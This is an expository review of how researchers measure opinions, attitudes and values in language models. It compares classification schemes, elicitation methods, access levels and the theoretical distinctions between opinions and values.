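# How opinions and values in language models are measured: a classification of the methods

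## What is being measured and how the methods are classified

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting how a given text continues. Hundreds of millions of people now use products that run on such models to look things up, draft documents and get advice, and the text they get often favours one side. A model helping with an essay on pensions may favour one policy, and a model giving advice on a job offer may value time with one's children above the salary. Since the early 2020s, researchers in computer science, political science and psychology have tried to measure such leanings, mostly by giving models questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people. Some worry that a widely used product nudges its users in one political direction. Developers want to check whether training has instilled the values they intended. Some survey researchers hope that a model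 can stand in for human respondents, which would save a lot of money if it worked.

An attitude is an evaluation of a particular object, such as a policy, a group or a person. An opinion is an attitude expressed in words, and most studies treat the two as one category. A value is a general standard of what matters, such as security or fairness, that should hold across many objects and situations. An item is a single question or statement in a questionnaire. "The retirement age should be raised" is an opinion item because respondents agree or disagree with one policy. The World Values Survey, which social scientists have run in around a hundred countries since 1981, includes an item meant to measure a value. Respondents say how important family is in their lives, choosing one of four answers from "very important" to "not at all important".

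A language model has no family and will never retire, so it is unclear what its answers to questions about such things measure. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in their review *Large language model psychometrics*, take the cautious view that a model's "values" are systematic patterns in its responses and that the word implies nothing about an inner mental state. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, borrow a social science definition in which an attitude requires an object, an agent, and an act of constructing and evaluating the object. For a model, they locate that act in its internal mechanisms, but almost all the work they review examines only the model's outputs.

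It is also unclear whether a model counts as one respondent or many. Developers train it on text by an enormous number of people, and Ma and colleagues cite the view that it is a "superposition of perspectives". Ye and colleagues find that some researchers treat the model as an individual and check that its answer stays the same when the question changes slightly. Others treat it as a population, vary the prompt to produce hundreds of simulated respondents, and compute statistics across them. The choice affects what counts as a good result. If a model agrees with a higher retirement age in 60 runs out of 100, researchers who treat it as an individual would consider its answer unstable, while those who treat it as a population would read the split as the distribution of opinion.

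### From a prompt to an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. Ye and colleagues write this as

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, $f$ is the function that the network computes, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training has set, usually billions of them. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. Everything before the next token enters into $x_{<t}$: the question, the order of the answer options, any instruction to answer as a retired teacher from Ohio, and whatever the model has already written. Any of these can shift the probabilities.

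There are two ways of picking the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt yields the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the likely tokens. The network first produces a raw score $z_i$, or logit, for each token $i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by

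$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

with $T$ as the temperature. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after the retirement item a model at temperature 1 gives "agree" a probability of 0.6 and "disagree" 0.4. Sampling then produces "agree" in about 60 runs of 100. At temperature 0.5 the figure is about 69, at temperature 2 about 55, and under greedy decoding it is 100. One researcher could report a firm supporter of later retirement and another a nearly even split, from the same model and the same question.

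The meaning of the probabilities depends on which stages of training the model has gone through. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token on a huge collection of books, articles and websites. The resulting base model continues text without any tendency to answer questions. Given "The retirement age should be raised", it may well continue with "to 67, the minister said", as a newspaper would. To elicit an opinion, the researcher has to write the prompt so that one of the answer options is the natural continuation. In post-training, the developer uses human-written examples or human ratings of the model's output to train it to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned model responds to the item, though it may decline to take a side or present both sides. Its answer reflects the developer's decisions as well as the patterns in the original text. Most research concerns instruction-tuned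 models because the public uses them.

### Two senses of "probing"

The word "probing" has two meanings in this field, which causes some confusion. In its everyday sense it means putting questions to a model, as when *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) sends questions to ten models and scores the replies. In research on the inner workings of networks, a probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces while the model computes the next token. For example, a researcher can record these numbers for a thousand texts for and against a higher retirement age, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the numbers alone. If the classifier also succeeds on texts that it did not see in training, the activity contains information about the stance of the text. "Internal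 probe" is the safer name for such a classifier. Ma and colleagues use "probing" in both senses, for questioning a model without examples and for a study that trained a classifier to predict whether an answer is true.

### Sorting by construct and by stage

Ma and colleagues sort the literature in two ways. One is by construct, the property a study sets out to measure, which separates attitudes and opinions from values. Studies of opinions mostly draw on US polls, such as the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Studies of values draw on the World Values Survey, surveys of national cultures and questionnaires about morality.

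Their other classification follows the four stages of a measurement. At the input stage, the researcher writes the prompt. The retirement item may appear plainly, with a persona prompt (an instruction to answer as a described person), or with a perturbation (a change that should not affect the answer, such as reversed options or a paraphrase). At the model stage, the researcher decides how to run the model. Most commonly it is run without examples, but it can also be given a few worked examples in the prompt, trained further on partisan text, or run over several turns, sometimes in discussion with other models. At the output stage, the researcher extracts an answer from either the probabilities of the option letters or the written text. At the evaluation stage, the researcher scores the answers, compares them with those of human respondents, or computes how often they stay the same under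 perturbation.

This scheme is most useful when two studies disagree. If one team finds that a model favours later retirement and another finds that it does not, the stages list where the difference might come from. The list is incomplete, though. For example, it has no separate stage for decoding settings, which can change the result. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) gave models the World Values Survey in three languages and compared their answers with those of people in five countries. How closely the models resembled people depended on whether the models reasoned in writing before answering and whether decoding was greedy or used sampling.

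A larger gap is that the scheme has no category for behaviour. Its output stage covers only probabilities and text, but a model that chooses between two jobs and then does one of them, or that works through a task with a web browser and a command line, leaves a record of actions. The nearest entry is discussion among several models, which still measures the opinions that the models express before and after.

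Internal representations are also missing. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not closely examine the analysis of intermediate representations, and they note a lack of work linking the measurement of opinions to research on how networks function. This omission seems more serious than its brief mention among the limitations suggests, because their own definition places the forming of an attitude inside the model.

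### Sorting by test format, source and scoring

Ye and colleagues cover a broader range of topics. They treat models as the subjects of psychological tests and include personality and cognitive abilities along with values, morality and attitudes. They separate morality from values, whereas Ma and colleagues count it among the values, so the two reviews can label the same study of moral judgment differently.

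Their main addition is to classify methods by test format. A structured test has fixed questions and answer formats. An open-ended conversation lets the model reply freely, for example to a user who wants to know whether to move away from ageing parents for a better job. An agentic simulation gives the model a role in a situation and examines what it decides. The trade-off between these formats is familiar from research on people. Structured tests are cheap, scale well and can be scored by machine, but they resemble few of the situations in which people use models. The freer formats are closer to real use but harder to standardise, score and repeat.

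Ye and colleagues also record whether the items come from an established questionnaire, the researchers' own writing, or another language model. They sort prompts into four types: plain prompts, role-playing prompts, prompts meant to improve performance, and deliberately perturbed prompts. For scoring, they distinguish closed answers, which a fixed rule can convert into numbers, from open answers, which must be scored with a word list, a model or a human reader. Unlike Ma and colleagues, they discuss decoding settings separately.

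The listed examples for attitudes and opinions include structured tests and open-ended conversations but no agentic simulations, whereas those for values and morality include all three. This is probably because opinions are hard to turn into actions. It is easy to write a scenario in which honesty conflicts with loyalty, but much less obvious what a model would have to do to show that it favours a higher retirement age. It could choose between drafting a speech for the reform and drafting one against it, but its choice might reflect its preferences about speeches more than its view on pensions. A strict definition of "agentic" does not explain the gap, since some of the agentic studies of values and morality only describe a dilemma to the model in writing and ask for a decision, with no tools and no task to carry out.

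Ye and colleagues mention internal activity when they discuss whether tests are valid and how developers can alter a model's traits, but they don't include it among their test formats.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish what people say they prefer from what their choices show, because the two often differ. Researchers also apply this distinction to language models, but they disagree about what counts as a choice.

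In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) define a stated preference as what a model endorses in reply to an abstract question, and a revealed preference as the pattern in its decisions when the prompt describes a specific situation. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) reject this distinction in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They cite a comparison from the earlier study in which the model says whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and is then told that it controls a trolley and must decide whether to divert it. They object that the trolley is hypothetical and that the model had no reason to think it faced an actual choice. In their own experiments, a model picks one of two tasks and then has to perform it, so the choice at least has a consequence.

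The stricter usage of "revealed preference" is closer to the economists' meaning, because a model responding to a described dilemma is still saying what it would do. The looser usage is common, though, and it reflects a real difference between asking about a principle and asking about a case. Readers have to check which usage each study follows.

### Sorting by access

Finally, the methods differ in what the researcher can see. Some use only the text of prompts and replies. Others use token probabilities, which show how likely each answer option was. A third group uses the model's internal activity, which lets the researcher examine the computation that led to the answer.

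Writers on AI testing call the levels black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they disagree on the borders. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts both token probabilities and limited access to internal activity as grey-box. *Diff Mining* (2026), which presents a method for finding what extra training has changed in a model, counts the next-token distribution as grey-box and access to internals as white-box. The border in *Diff Mining* is more useful for measuring opinions because it separates token probabilities, which still describe the answer, from internal activity, which describes what happens before it.

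The access a provider gives to a model limits which methods researchers can use on it. Several early studies of opinions read the answer from token probabilities, which is no longer possible for many leading commercial models. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, an opinion article, Anthropic has never supplied these probabilities, OpenAI does not supply them for its GPT-5 models, and Google supplies them only for the twenty most likely tokens. Google may since have restricted access further. A user's post on its developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. On OpenAI's forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reproduces an error message saying that reasoning models do not support the feature. These sources are users' reports and one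 columnist's summary, and providers change their interfaces often, but they agree that access to token probabilities is limited.

There is a workaround. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), which deals with the question of whether a given model wrote a given text, estimates the missing probabilities by repetition. The researcher sends the same prompt $m$ times and counts:

$$\hat{p}(y) = \frac{\text{number of runs with answer } y}{m}$$

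The estimate is noisy. If the true share of "agree" is 60%, an estimate from 100 runs will usually fall within about ten percentage points of it. An option with a true probability of 1% will be missing from more than a third of such series. Researchers can't estimate internal activity this way, so those outside the companies can use internal probes only on models whose parameters the developer has published.

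### One study in four schemes

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, show how categories from different schemes can overlap. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values in pairs, such as truthfulness against privacy, and then gave them written dilemmas in which such values conflict. One version required the model to pick a side, while another also let it answer that it had no preference or that it depends.

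The construct measured in this study is values. Under Ma and colleagues' classification by stage, the researchers varied the answer options at the input stage and used deterministic decoding at the model stage. At the output stage, a second language model sorted the written replies into categories. At the evaluation stage, the researchers ranked the values and correlated the two rankings.

The study uses two of the formats in Ye and colleagues' scheme. The paired comparisons are a structured test, and the dilemmas would count as an agentic simulation by the standard they apply to other written dilemmas. The dilemmas are also synthetic items, because a language model expanded them from short seed questions.

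Mahajan and colleagues call the paired comparisons stated preferences and the choices in the dilemmas revealed preferences. Both count as stated under Wang and colleagues' standard, because no model had to carry out what it chose. The whole study requires access only to the models' text.

So the study has one label under access, two under test format, and either one or two under stated and revealed preferences, depending on whose definition the reader uses. None of these labels can be inferred from the others. The study's main finding was that agreement between the two rankings rose or collapsed depending on the answer options the models had. This finding concerns the input stage, and the division into stated and revealed preferences would hide it.

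### The families of methods

For practical purposes the methods fall into five families.

| Method family | What it observes | Access it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed questions | The option the model picks, or the answer distribution over the options | Text; token probabilities to read the distribution directly | Wording, language, option order or answer format moves the result |
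| Free text | The stance or the values in essays, advice and conversation | Text | The score depends on the person or model that reads the text |
| Choices in described dilemmas | What the model says it would do in a particular case | Text | Nothing follows from the choice, so it may be one more statement |
| Choices of tasks that the model then performs | Which task the model takes on, and the work it does | Text, plus a log of actions where the model uses tools | The model favours whichever option comes first or second; few opinions translate into tasks |
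| Internal probes | Patterns of internal activity that go with a stance or a value | Internal activity | The probe finds information that plays no part in the answer |

The weakness of closed questions is the best documented. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) gave eight open models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis, in 300 configurations that varied the language, instructions, answer format and other features. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format each strongly affected a model's position. A single run would have given one of these positions without showing how much it could vary. More generally, *Large language models and surveys*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states that systematic biases in how models respond confound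 the comparison with human opinion.

Free-text answers are not limited to fixed options, but a person or a model has to interpret them. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, each model gave 40 questionnaire answers and 1,440 replies to questions in which values conflict, and GPT-4o scored the replies. On the questionnaire, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.874 on average with the models' own ratings. This gives some support for GPT-4o's scoring, but a questionnaire answer is much easier to score than a page of advice that weighs one value against another.

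Described dilemmas seem to measure something different from questionnaires. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared questionnaire scores with choices in scenarios and found a correlation of only 0.3 in models, against 0.4 in people. We cannot tell from this low correlation which method is closer to what a model would do in a real situation.

Tasks that the model has to perform come nearer to that, but they also have a flaw. Wang and colleagues found that several of their 20 models strongly favoured an option because of its position in the prompt. They randomised the order of the options and estimated the effect of position separately so that they could remove it from the scores. Without this step, researchers could mistake a tendency to pick the first option for a preference.

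Internal probes have a different problem. They can detect information about a stance that the network does not use to produce its answer. A network may also represent values in more than one way. Ye and colleagues report a study by Han and colleagues (2025) in which a model used partly different components to express values learned in training and values specified in a prompt, although the resulting text could look much the same.

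## Telling opinions and attitudes apart from values

A value should hold across many situations, so calling a model's answer a value claims more than calling it an opinion. If a model agrees that the retirement age should rise, a researcher learns something about its answers on pensions, but if it puts security above freedom, the researcher expects to learn something about its answers on policing, migration and savings too. Social scientists have never agreed on how to distinguish the two, even in people. Bergmann (1998) cites a 1972 count of 500 definitions of "attitude" and a 1995 count of nearly 200 definitions of "value".

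### Definitions from the study of people

Researchers have long defined an opinion as an attitude put into words. *Opinion-Attitude Methodology*, an early appraisal of polling techniques, notes that this definition is common, and the psychologist Daniel Katz defined opinion similarly in 1960. According to Ma and colleagues' summary, Katz considered an attitude a lasting orientation toward some object, and an opinion the form in which other people can see it. Nobody can observe the attitude directly, so an interviewer who hears "they should leave pensions alone" has to infer it.

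Katz also asked what attitudes do for the people who have them. *Attitudes*, an encyclopedia article by Rokeach and Smith, lists his four answers. An attitude can help people get on in their surroundings, protect them from unwelcome truths about themselves, express their values, or organize what they know. One worker may oppose later retirement out of a sense of fairness, and another because their coworkers do. Both would give the same survey answer, but only the first is expressing a value.

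Bergman (1998), in *A theoretical note on the differences between attitudes, opinions, and values*, warned that using the three terms indiscriminately leads to messy arguments and misread findings. He nonetheless treats attitude and opinion as synonyms, and the distinction he cares about is between these and values. In the definitions that Ma and colleagues quote from him, an attitude is an agent's evaluation of an object. A value is the evaluation of "an array of objects" by "a group of agents", so, taken literally, nobody can hold a value alone.

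His companion paper illustrates the difference with individualism. A researcher can treat individualism as an attitude object and ask whether people should make important decisions without consulting others. To identify it as a value, the researcher has to look for a pattern across several answers, such as a preference for working alone, a habit of deciding alone and a view of people as independent of their surroundings. Bergmann adds that researchers have to convince their audience that the items indicate the value.

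For Rokeach, an individual can hold a value without any group. He defines a value as a belief about how one ought to behave, such as with sincerity or compassion, or about what state of affairs is worth attaining, such as security, freedom or equality. The belief is central to a person's whole belief system and does not depend on any particular object or situation. He estimates that an adult has tens of thousands of beliefs and hundreds of attitudes "but only dozens of values", which the person ranks by importance. He developed this account in his 1973 book *The Nature of Human Values*.

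The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory dates from 1992, also starts from the individual. *Worldviews and the role of social values that underlie them* summarises his definition of a value as a subjective belief that carries feeling, refers to a desirable goal, is ranked against the person's other values, and sets a standard for judgements and decisions. Schwartz distinguishes ten broad types, which he arranges in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. People who care a lot about one type tend to care about its neighbours too, and less about the types opposite it, so the theory predicts which answers should correlate.

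An older definition, from the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn, treats a value as a conception of the desirable that may belong to an individual or to a group, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology. The choice between these definitions rarely matters much in research on people, because surveys include many individuals and groups, but it determines whether a language model can have values at all.

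### Two categories for a literature on models

Ma and colleagues used a simple scheme to sort dozens of studies into two categories. The first covers attitudes and opinions, which they treat as positions that prevail in society and that timely surveys and polls capture. The second covers values, the deeper ethical and cultural beliefs that guide individual and collective behaviour and are usually more stable.

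This classification is sensible, but it departs from the definitions it cites. It uses stability to separate values from attitudes, whereas Katz regarded attitudes as lasting, and Rokeach called them "relatively enduring" and suggested that they should at least stay the same when someone repeats the test. Rokeach used stability to separate attitudes from passing states of mind. The classification also gives little attention to Bergman's group of agents. For attitudes, Ma and colleagues name the model as the agent and the topic as the object. They don't do the same for values, which would require saying which group a single model amounts to.

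Ye and colleagues follow Bergman on attitudes but take their definition of values from Schwartz, who describes them as enduring beliefs that guide behaviour and reflect what is important to an individual or group. The two reviews therefore use the same two terms but base "values" on different theories. Ye and colleagues can count a questionnaire score from one model as a value without the further argument that Bergman's definition requires.

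*An Attitude on Attitude Research* (1928) said that attitudes and values were impossible to tell apart in practice, and that most research on attitudes was really research on opinions. The second criticism still applies to much of the work on models, which records what they write in reply to a question. Researchers mostly avoid the first problem by classifying each item by the questionnaire it comes from, so an item from a poll counts as a measure of opinion and an item from a values survey counts as a measure of values. This is convenient, but values surveys contain many questions about particular policies and acts.

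### Neighbouring concepts

Four other things often turn up in the same questionnaires.

Ye and colleagues define a moral judgement as sorting an intention, a decision or an action into right or wrong. "It was wrong of him to read her letters" is a moral judgement about one act. Someone may reach that judgement by applying a value, such as respect for privacy, but the judgement and the value are different. Many values also have little to do with morality. Schwartz's list includes hedonism and stimulation, and a person can value an exciting life without thinking it wrong to live a dull one.

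Personality concerns how someone tends to behave, which can differ from what they value. An untidy person, for example, may value order highly. Ye and colleagues define personality traits, values, morality and attitudes separately, but blur the distinction a little by grouping them all as "personality constructs", in contrast to cognitive abilities.

Factual beliefs are harder to separate from opinions and attitudes. *Mental health nurses' measured attitudes to people and practice*, a review of British research, makes the usual distinction. A belief expresses agreement that a proposition is factually correct, without the positive or negative evaluation that makes an attitude. "A higher retirement age would reduce the deficit" is a belief, and "the retirement age should be raised" is an opinion. Rokeach rejected this distinction, arguing that even the belief that the earth is round involves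 feeling, which goes unnoticed because nobody disputes the belief. When most people thought the earth was flat, challenging that view would have stirred feeling. He may be right about people, but the usual distinction still works better for classifying items, because a claim about the deficit has a correct answer, which a model may get right or wrong, and nobody should read its reply as a political leaning.

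A preference ranks options against each other. It may rest on an attitude, but liking something is different from thinking it good. Rokeach's examples are a reader who considers T. S. Eliot's poetry good but doesn't like it, and a smoker who enjoys cigarettes but thinks smoking is bad. Whether the smoker has a cigarette depends on whether the enjoyment or the disapproval is stronger. A choice between two options therefore shows a preference but not the reason for it, which is a recurring difficulty for methods based on choices.

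### A test for a single item

An item probably measures a value if it concerns many objects, the answer would not change with the news, and the answer helps to explain answers to other questions. An item about one object, whose answer would change with the news and does not help to explain other answers, probably measures an opinion. The table applies these three criteria to four items that could easily appear in a study of models.

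| Item | One object or many? | Would it change with the news? | Does it explain other answers? | Best classified as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The retirement age should be raised" | One policy | Yes, for example during a pension reform | Very few | Opinion |
| "How important is family in your life?" | One thing, but relevant to many situations | Hardly | Plausibly, on childcare, work and where to live | Sign of a value |
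| "Is abortion justifiable?" | One kind of act | Sometimes, for example after a court ruling | It predicts many, which is not the same | Opinion containing a moral judgement |
| "Which matters more, freedom or equality?" | Many | Hardly | Plausibly, on taxes, speech and schooling | Value |

Only the retirement age is easy to classify. The family item has the form of an attitude item, because it asks respondents to rate a single thing. But it looks like a value because someone who answers "very important" might make many decisions differently, such as whether to take a job abroad or take in an elderly parent. As with individualism, the researcher needs a pattern of answers to establish this, so the item alone is a rather weak sign of a value.

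Researchers are most likely to disagree about whether answers on abortion express opinions or values. In the World Values Survey, respondents rate abortion and other acts from never to always justifiable. Despite the survey's title, a rating of abortion is an opinion, because it concerns one kind of act. It predicts a person's views on other subjects fairly well, which makes it look like a value. But all these views may come from a common source, such as religious upbringing, in which case the answer on abortion explains none of the others.

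Freedom and equality are both on Rokeach's list of ideal goals, and asking which matters more reflects his idea that values have an order of importance. But the question is crude, because a respondent may rank freedom first when thinking of censorship and equality first when thinking of hospitals. Bergmann notes that people can hold seemingly inconsistent values at once, and that which one is most prominent depends on the situation.

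The question about the news needs adjusting for a language model, because its parameters stay fixed after release. Its answers don't follow events unless the developer trains a new version or someone puts the news into the prompt. A researcher can place a report on a pension deficit before the questions and see which answers change. Answers to value items should change less than answers to opinion items.

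### The argument for using the distinction on models

The case for sorting a model's answers into opinions and values depends on four assumptions: that values are more general than opinions, that they are more stable, that they explain opinions, and that a model can hold either. Researchers usually take these assumptions from the study of people. Any of them could be false for models, and if one is, a value score only summarizes some questionnaire answers.

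#### Are a model's values more general than its opinions?

A person's values are, by definition, general standards that apply to many different objects. To attribute a value to a language model, researchers have to show that its answers about many different objects follow a common standard.

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) used Schwartz's theory to test whether models' values are organized like people's. They gave models a values questionnaire under several prompts, then checked whether the values had the same order of importance as in people and correlated with each other in the same way. The results depended on the prompt, and came close to the human data under what they call value anchoring, where the prompt tells the model to answer as a person to whom a particular value matters.

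This is weaker evidence than it looks. The anchoring prompt provides one value and the model fills in the others, which it can do well even if its ordinary answers aren't based on any standard. It does need knowledge of how values go together in people, but it could pick that up from novels, advice columns and psychology textbooks.

Correlations in human data come from differences between respondents. One model asked repeatedly under the same prompt gives similar answers, so the researchers have to create differences by varying the prompt. They could instead use many models, but Ye and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found that models behave in systematically similar ways. A sample of thirty models may therefore contain far fewer than thirty independent respondents.

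*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tested generality in another way. It used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to compare a model's answers across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The models, which included Llama 3 and GPT-4o, were relatively consistent in all four respects, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Consistency varied more from topic to topic in models trained further after pre-training than in base models, and in this the further-trained models resembled the study's 165 human participants.

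This finding suggests that a model's answers aren't just noise, but it is less clear whether it concerns values. By the item test, most questions about euthanasia or women's rights ask for opinions, because each is about one practice or policy. A model that answers ten questions on euthanasia consistently has a steady position on euthanasia. It would be evidence of a value if a standard such as personal autonomy also explained the model's answers on drug laws and vaccination, but consistency within one topic doesn't measure that.

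#### Are they more stable?

Psychologists assess stability in people by repeating a questionnaire after weeks or years. Repeating it a month later with an unchanged model doesn't measure stability, because the same parameters produce the same probabilities, so stability in a model has to mean consistency across contexts or versions.

In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) varied the text that models were given before questionnaires on personal values, cultural values and personality. The scores changed when the text implied certain values, as one would expect, but also when it had no obvious bearing on values. The researchers concluded that it is misleading to credit a model with a set of values, and better to think of it as a superposition of perspectives, some of which a given context brings out.

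In a follow-up, *Stick to Your Role!* (2024), Kovač and colleagues measured this more carefully. Models from six families held simulated conversations on various topics and then filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. The researchers used two measures from psychology. Rank-order stability is the degree to which respondents keep their order relative to each other, for example whether the simulated person who cares most about tradition after a chat about cooking still does after a chat about chess. Ipsative stability is the degree to which one respondent's values keep their order, for example whether tradition still ranks above achievement. Models in the Mistral, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 and Qwen families were more stable than those in the Llama 2 and Phi families. When the models played particular people, rank-order stability was low, and it fell further as the conversations grew longer.

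Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rankings are of little use for judging current ones. The general finding has more recent support. Ye and colleagues, whose review covers work up to its revision in 2026, still describe value profiles as highly dependent on context, and the models they list as evidence include two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They also report that value orientations change between versions of the same model family.

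Someone who thinks models have values can reply that context affects people too. Rokeach held that behaviour always involves at least two attitudes, one toward the object and one toward the situation where the person encounters it, so a different response in a different situation doesn't prove that the attitude toward the object has changed. Someone who has just heard a talk on burglary may well rate security higher. However, this reply only covers cases in which the preceding text was relevant.

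In any case, these studies can't show that values are more stable than opinions, because they test only value items. To compare the two, a researcher would have to give the same models both opinion items and value items, apply the same changes of context to both, and see which answers change more. Chatterjee's work on the Political Compass Test has the same limitation, because it tests only opinion items.

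#### Do they explain opinions?

Rokeach (1968), in *The Role of Values in Public Opinion Research*, argued that the field should give more attention to values than to attitudes, rather than the reverse. If dozens of values lie behind hundreds of attitudes, measuring the values is more efficient. Studies of people lend some support to this. *What's Driving the Public?*, a comparison of political attitudes across countries, cites considerable research in which values and norms predict political attitudes better than economic self-interest does.

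Individual links between values and attitudes can be modest, however. *Values and attitude certainty* reports a pretest in which 182 people rated the importance of various values and their support for civil rights policies. The researchers combined the ratings for equality, social justice and broadmindedness, and adjusted for some people's tendency to rate every value as important. The combined rating had a correlation of 0.25 with support for the policies, which means it accounted for about 6% of the variation in support. The measure of the three values was not very reliable, which would have lowered the correlation, but the researchers had also chosen this case because the connection seemed intuitive.

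Bergmann doubts more generally that attitudes are merely extensions of values. If they were, and values were stable, it would be hard to explain why some attitudes are unstable or how attitudes change. He suggests that an attitude may come from a mixture of values, from the constraints of the situation, or from psychological processes that nobody can trace to a value. Katz's four functions of attitudes also suggest that attitudes can have sources other than values, although Rokeach thought that two of these functions, self-protection and the search for knowledge, might ultimately serve values too.

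In language models, a value and an opinion can also agree because the same prompt produced both. Ye and colleagues describe a study by Simmons (2023) in which a model's moral justifications matched whatever political identity the prompt suggested. A model told that it is conservative gives conservative opinions, along with the values that conservatives tend to give as reasons. A researcher who computed only the correlation would wrongly conclude that the value explains the opinion.

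The values that models state often agree poorly with their choices in particular cases. Ye and colleagues cite evidence of a systematic gap between models' stated moral principles and their judgements in such cases. *Knowing But Not Doing* similarly found only a weak correlation between questionnaire scores and scenario choices, though people did only slightly better, so the weakness is not unique to models.

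An experiment could provide stronger evidence than a correlation. A researcher could train a model further on texts that praise security but never mention pensions. If its answers on the retirement age then shifted in the direction one would expect from a concern for security, that would be reasonable evidence that something more general influences its opinion on the retirement age. Prompting the model to value security would be less convincing, for the reason Simmons's result shows.

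#### Can a model hold either?

Bergman's definition links values to the goals of a collective. The most natural way to apply this definition to a language model is to treat the model as a group, and Ma and colleagues argue that models have both an individual and a collective dimension. But unlike the members of a trade union or a congregation, the people whose writing ended up in a training set have no common goals, and most of them don't know that their writing is in it.

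Rokeach's and Schwartz's definitions of values require an individual who holds beliefs about what is desirable. Kovač and colleagues argue that a model is not such an individual because its answers depend too much on the perspective that the context induces. This seems most plausible for base models, which readily continue text written from very different perspectives. But developers train public-facing models to answer as one helpful assistant, and Ye and colleagues report that this training narrows the range of values that models express. These models therefore usually have a default perspective when no prompt asks for a role. Han and colleagues give this a little support with their finding that trained and prompted values have partly separate components inside the network.

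Moore and colleagues found that base models were more consistent than models with further training. This complicates the picture, because one would expect the opposite if training replaced a mixture of many people's opinions with those of one individual. The likely explanation is that both can produce consistent answers. A national poll repeated a week later gives nearly the same percentages, although no single person holds the average view. A stable answer distribution could equally come from a model with one settled but lukewarm opinion or from one that reproduces a mixture of other people's opinions.

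Many researchers, including Ye and colleagues, avoid the question by using "opinion", "attitude" and "value" only for patterns in a model's output. Ye and colleagues consider these patterns worth measuring because they affect users. They also mention a proposal to set aside variability in emotion, on the grounds that models lack the biological mechanisms behind it.

*Towards a Sociology of Attitudes* recommends using the words this way for people too, arguing that attitudes are more useful as observable characteristics than as hidden constructs. Rokeach did believe in hidden constructs, but he accepted that we can only infer a person's values from what the person says or does, and that nobody could detect a predisposition that never led to a response.

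A value defined as a pattern in a model's answers can't explain those same answers. If "this model values security" means that it gave pro-security answers to forty questions, then saying it gave those answers because it values security explains nothing. The premise that values explain answers must be dropped, or weakened to the claim that a pattern in one set of answers predicts answers to questions on other subjects, in other formats and in other contexts. Ye and colleagues report that values measured by questionnaires frequently differ from those that models express in open conversation. Until a score has been shown to predict answers in this way, it is safer to say that the model favours security on a particular questionnaire.

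## Choosing the questions

The choice of questionnaire can change which values a model appears to have. Ye and colleagues report that models answering Schwartz's own questionnaires tend to rate universalism and benevolence high and power and achievement low. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also scored models on Schwartz's ten values, but used questions from the World Values Survey. Stimulation, the wish for novelty and excitement, ranked first in nine of the twelve models the paper lists as closed-source.

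### Where the items come from

Researchers can take items from an established instrument, write their own, or have a language model generate them. Those who use an established instrument commonly keep the original wording and only reformat it as a prompt. The main reason to use one is that it comes with human data. For example, tens of thousands of people answer each wave of the World Values Survey, so researchers can compare a model's answers with theirs. For many instruments, psychologists have also checked whether people's answers to items meant to measure the same thing, such as security, are correlated.

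Questions written for people may not work for models. For example, a program can't sensibly answer how often it attends religious services. Reformatting a questionnaire can also undo some of the work that went into it. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reduced the answer scales of several moral questionnaires to "agree" and "disagree". This suited its purpose of describing a moral outlook to a model, but it would rule out a direct comparison with published human scores.

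Established items are also likely to be in the training data. Ye and colleagues call this data contamination and warn that a model may then reproduce memorised patterns. Contamination raises scores on a maths test, but its effect on a values questionnaire is harder to predict because the questions have no correct answers. Many of the items, scoring keys and discussions of typical results are online, and a model that has learned which item belongs to which value could produce the standard profile of a kind, fair-minded person. Models also lean toward socially desirable answers when they describe themselves, which would produce a similar profile. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom prove that a model has seen an item, but they can write new items for the same values and check whether the model's scores stay about the same.

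Items that researchers write avoid this problem at first. They can also resemble what people ask models, like the advice-seeking questions in ValueBench, or cover many disputed topics, as IssueBench does. But nobody knows how people would answer them until the researchers run a survey. The researchers' own views can also affect the wording. For example, "Should workers have to wait longer for the pension they earned?" and "Should the pension age keep pace with life expectancy?" are about the same reform but will probably get different answers. And once the researchers publish their items, the next generation of models may be trained on them.

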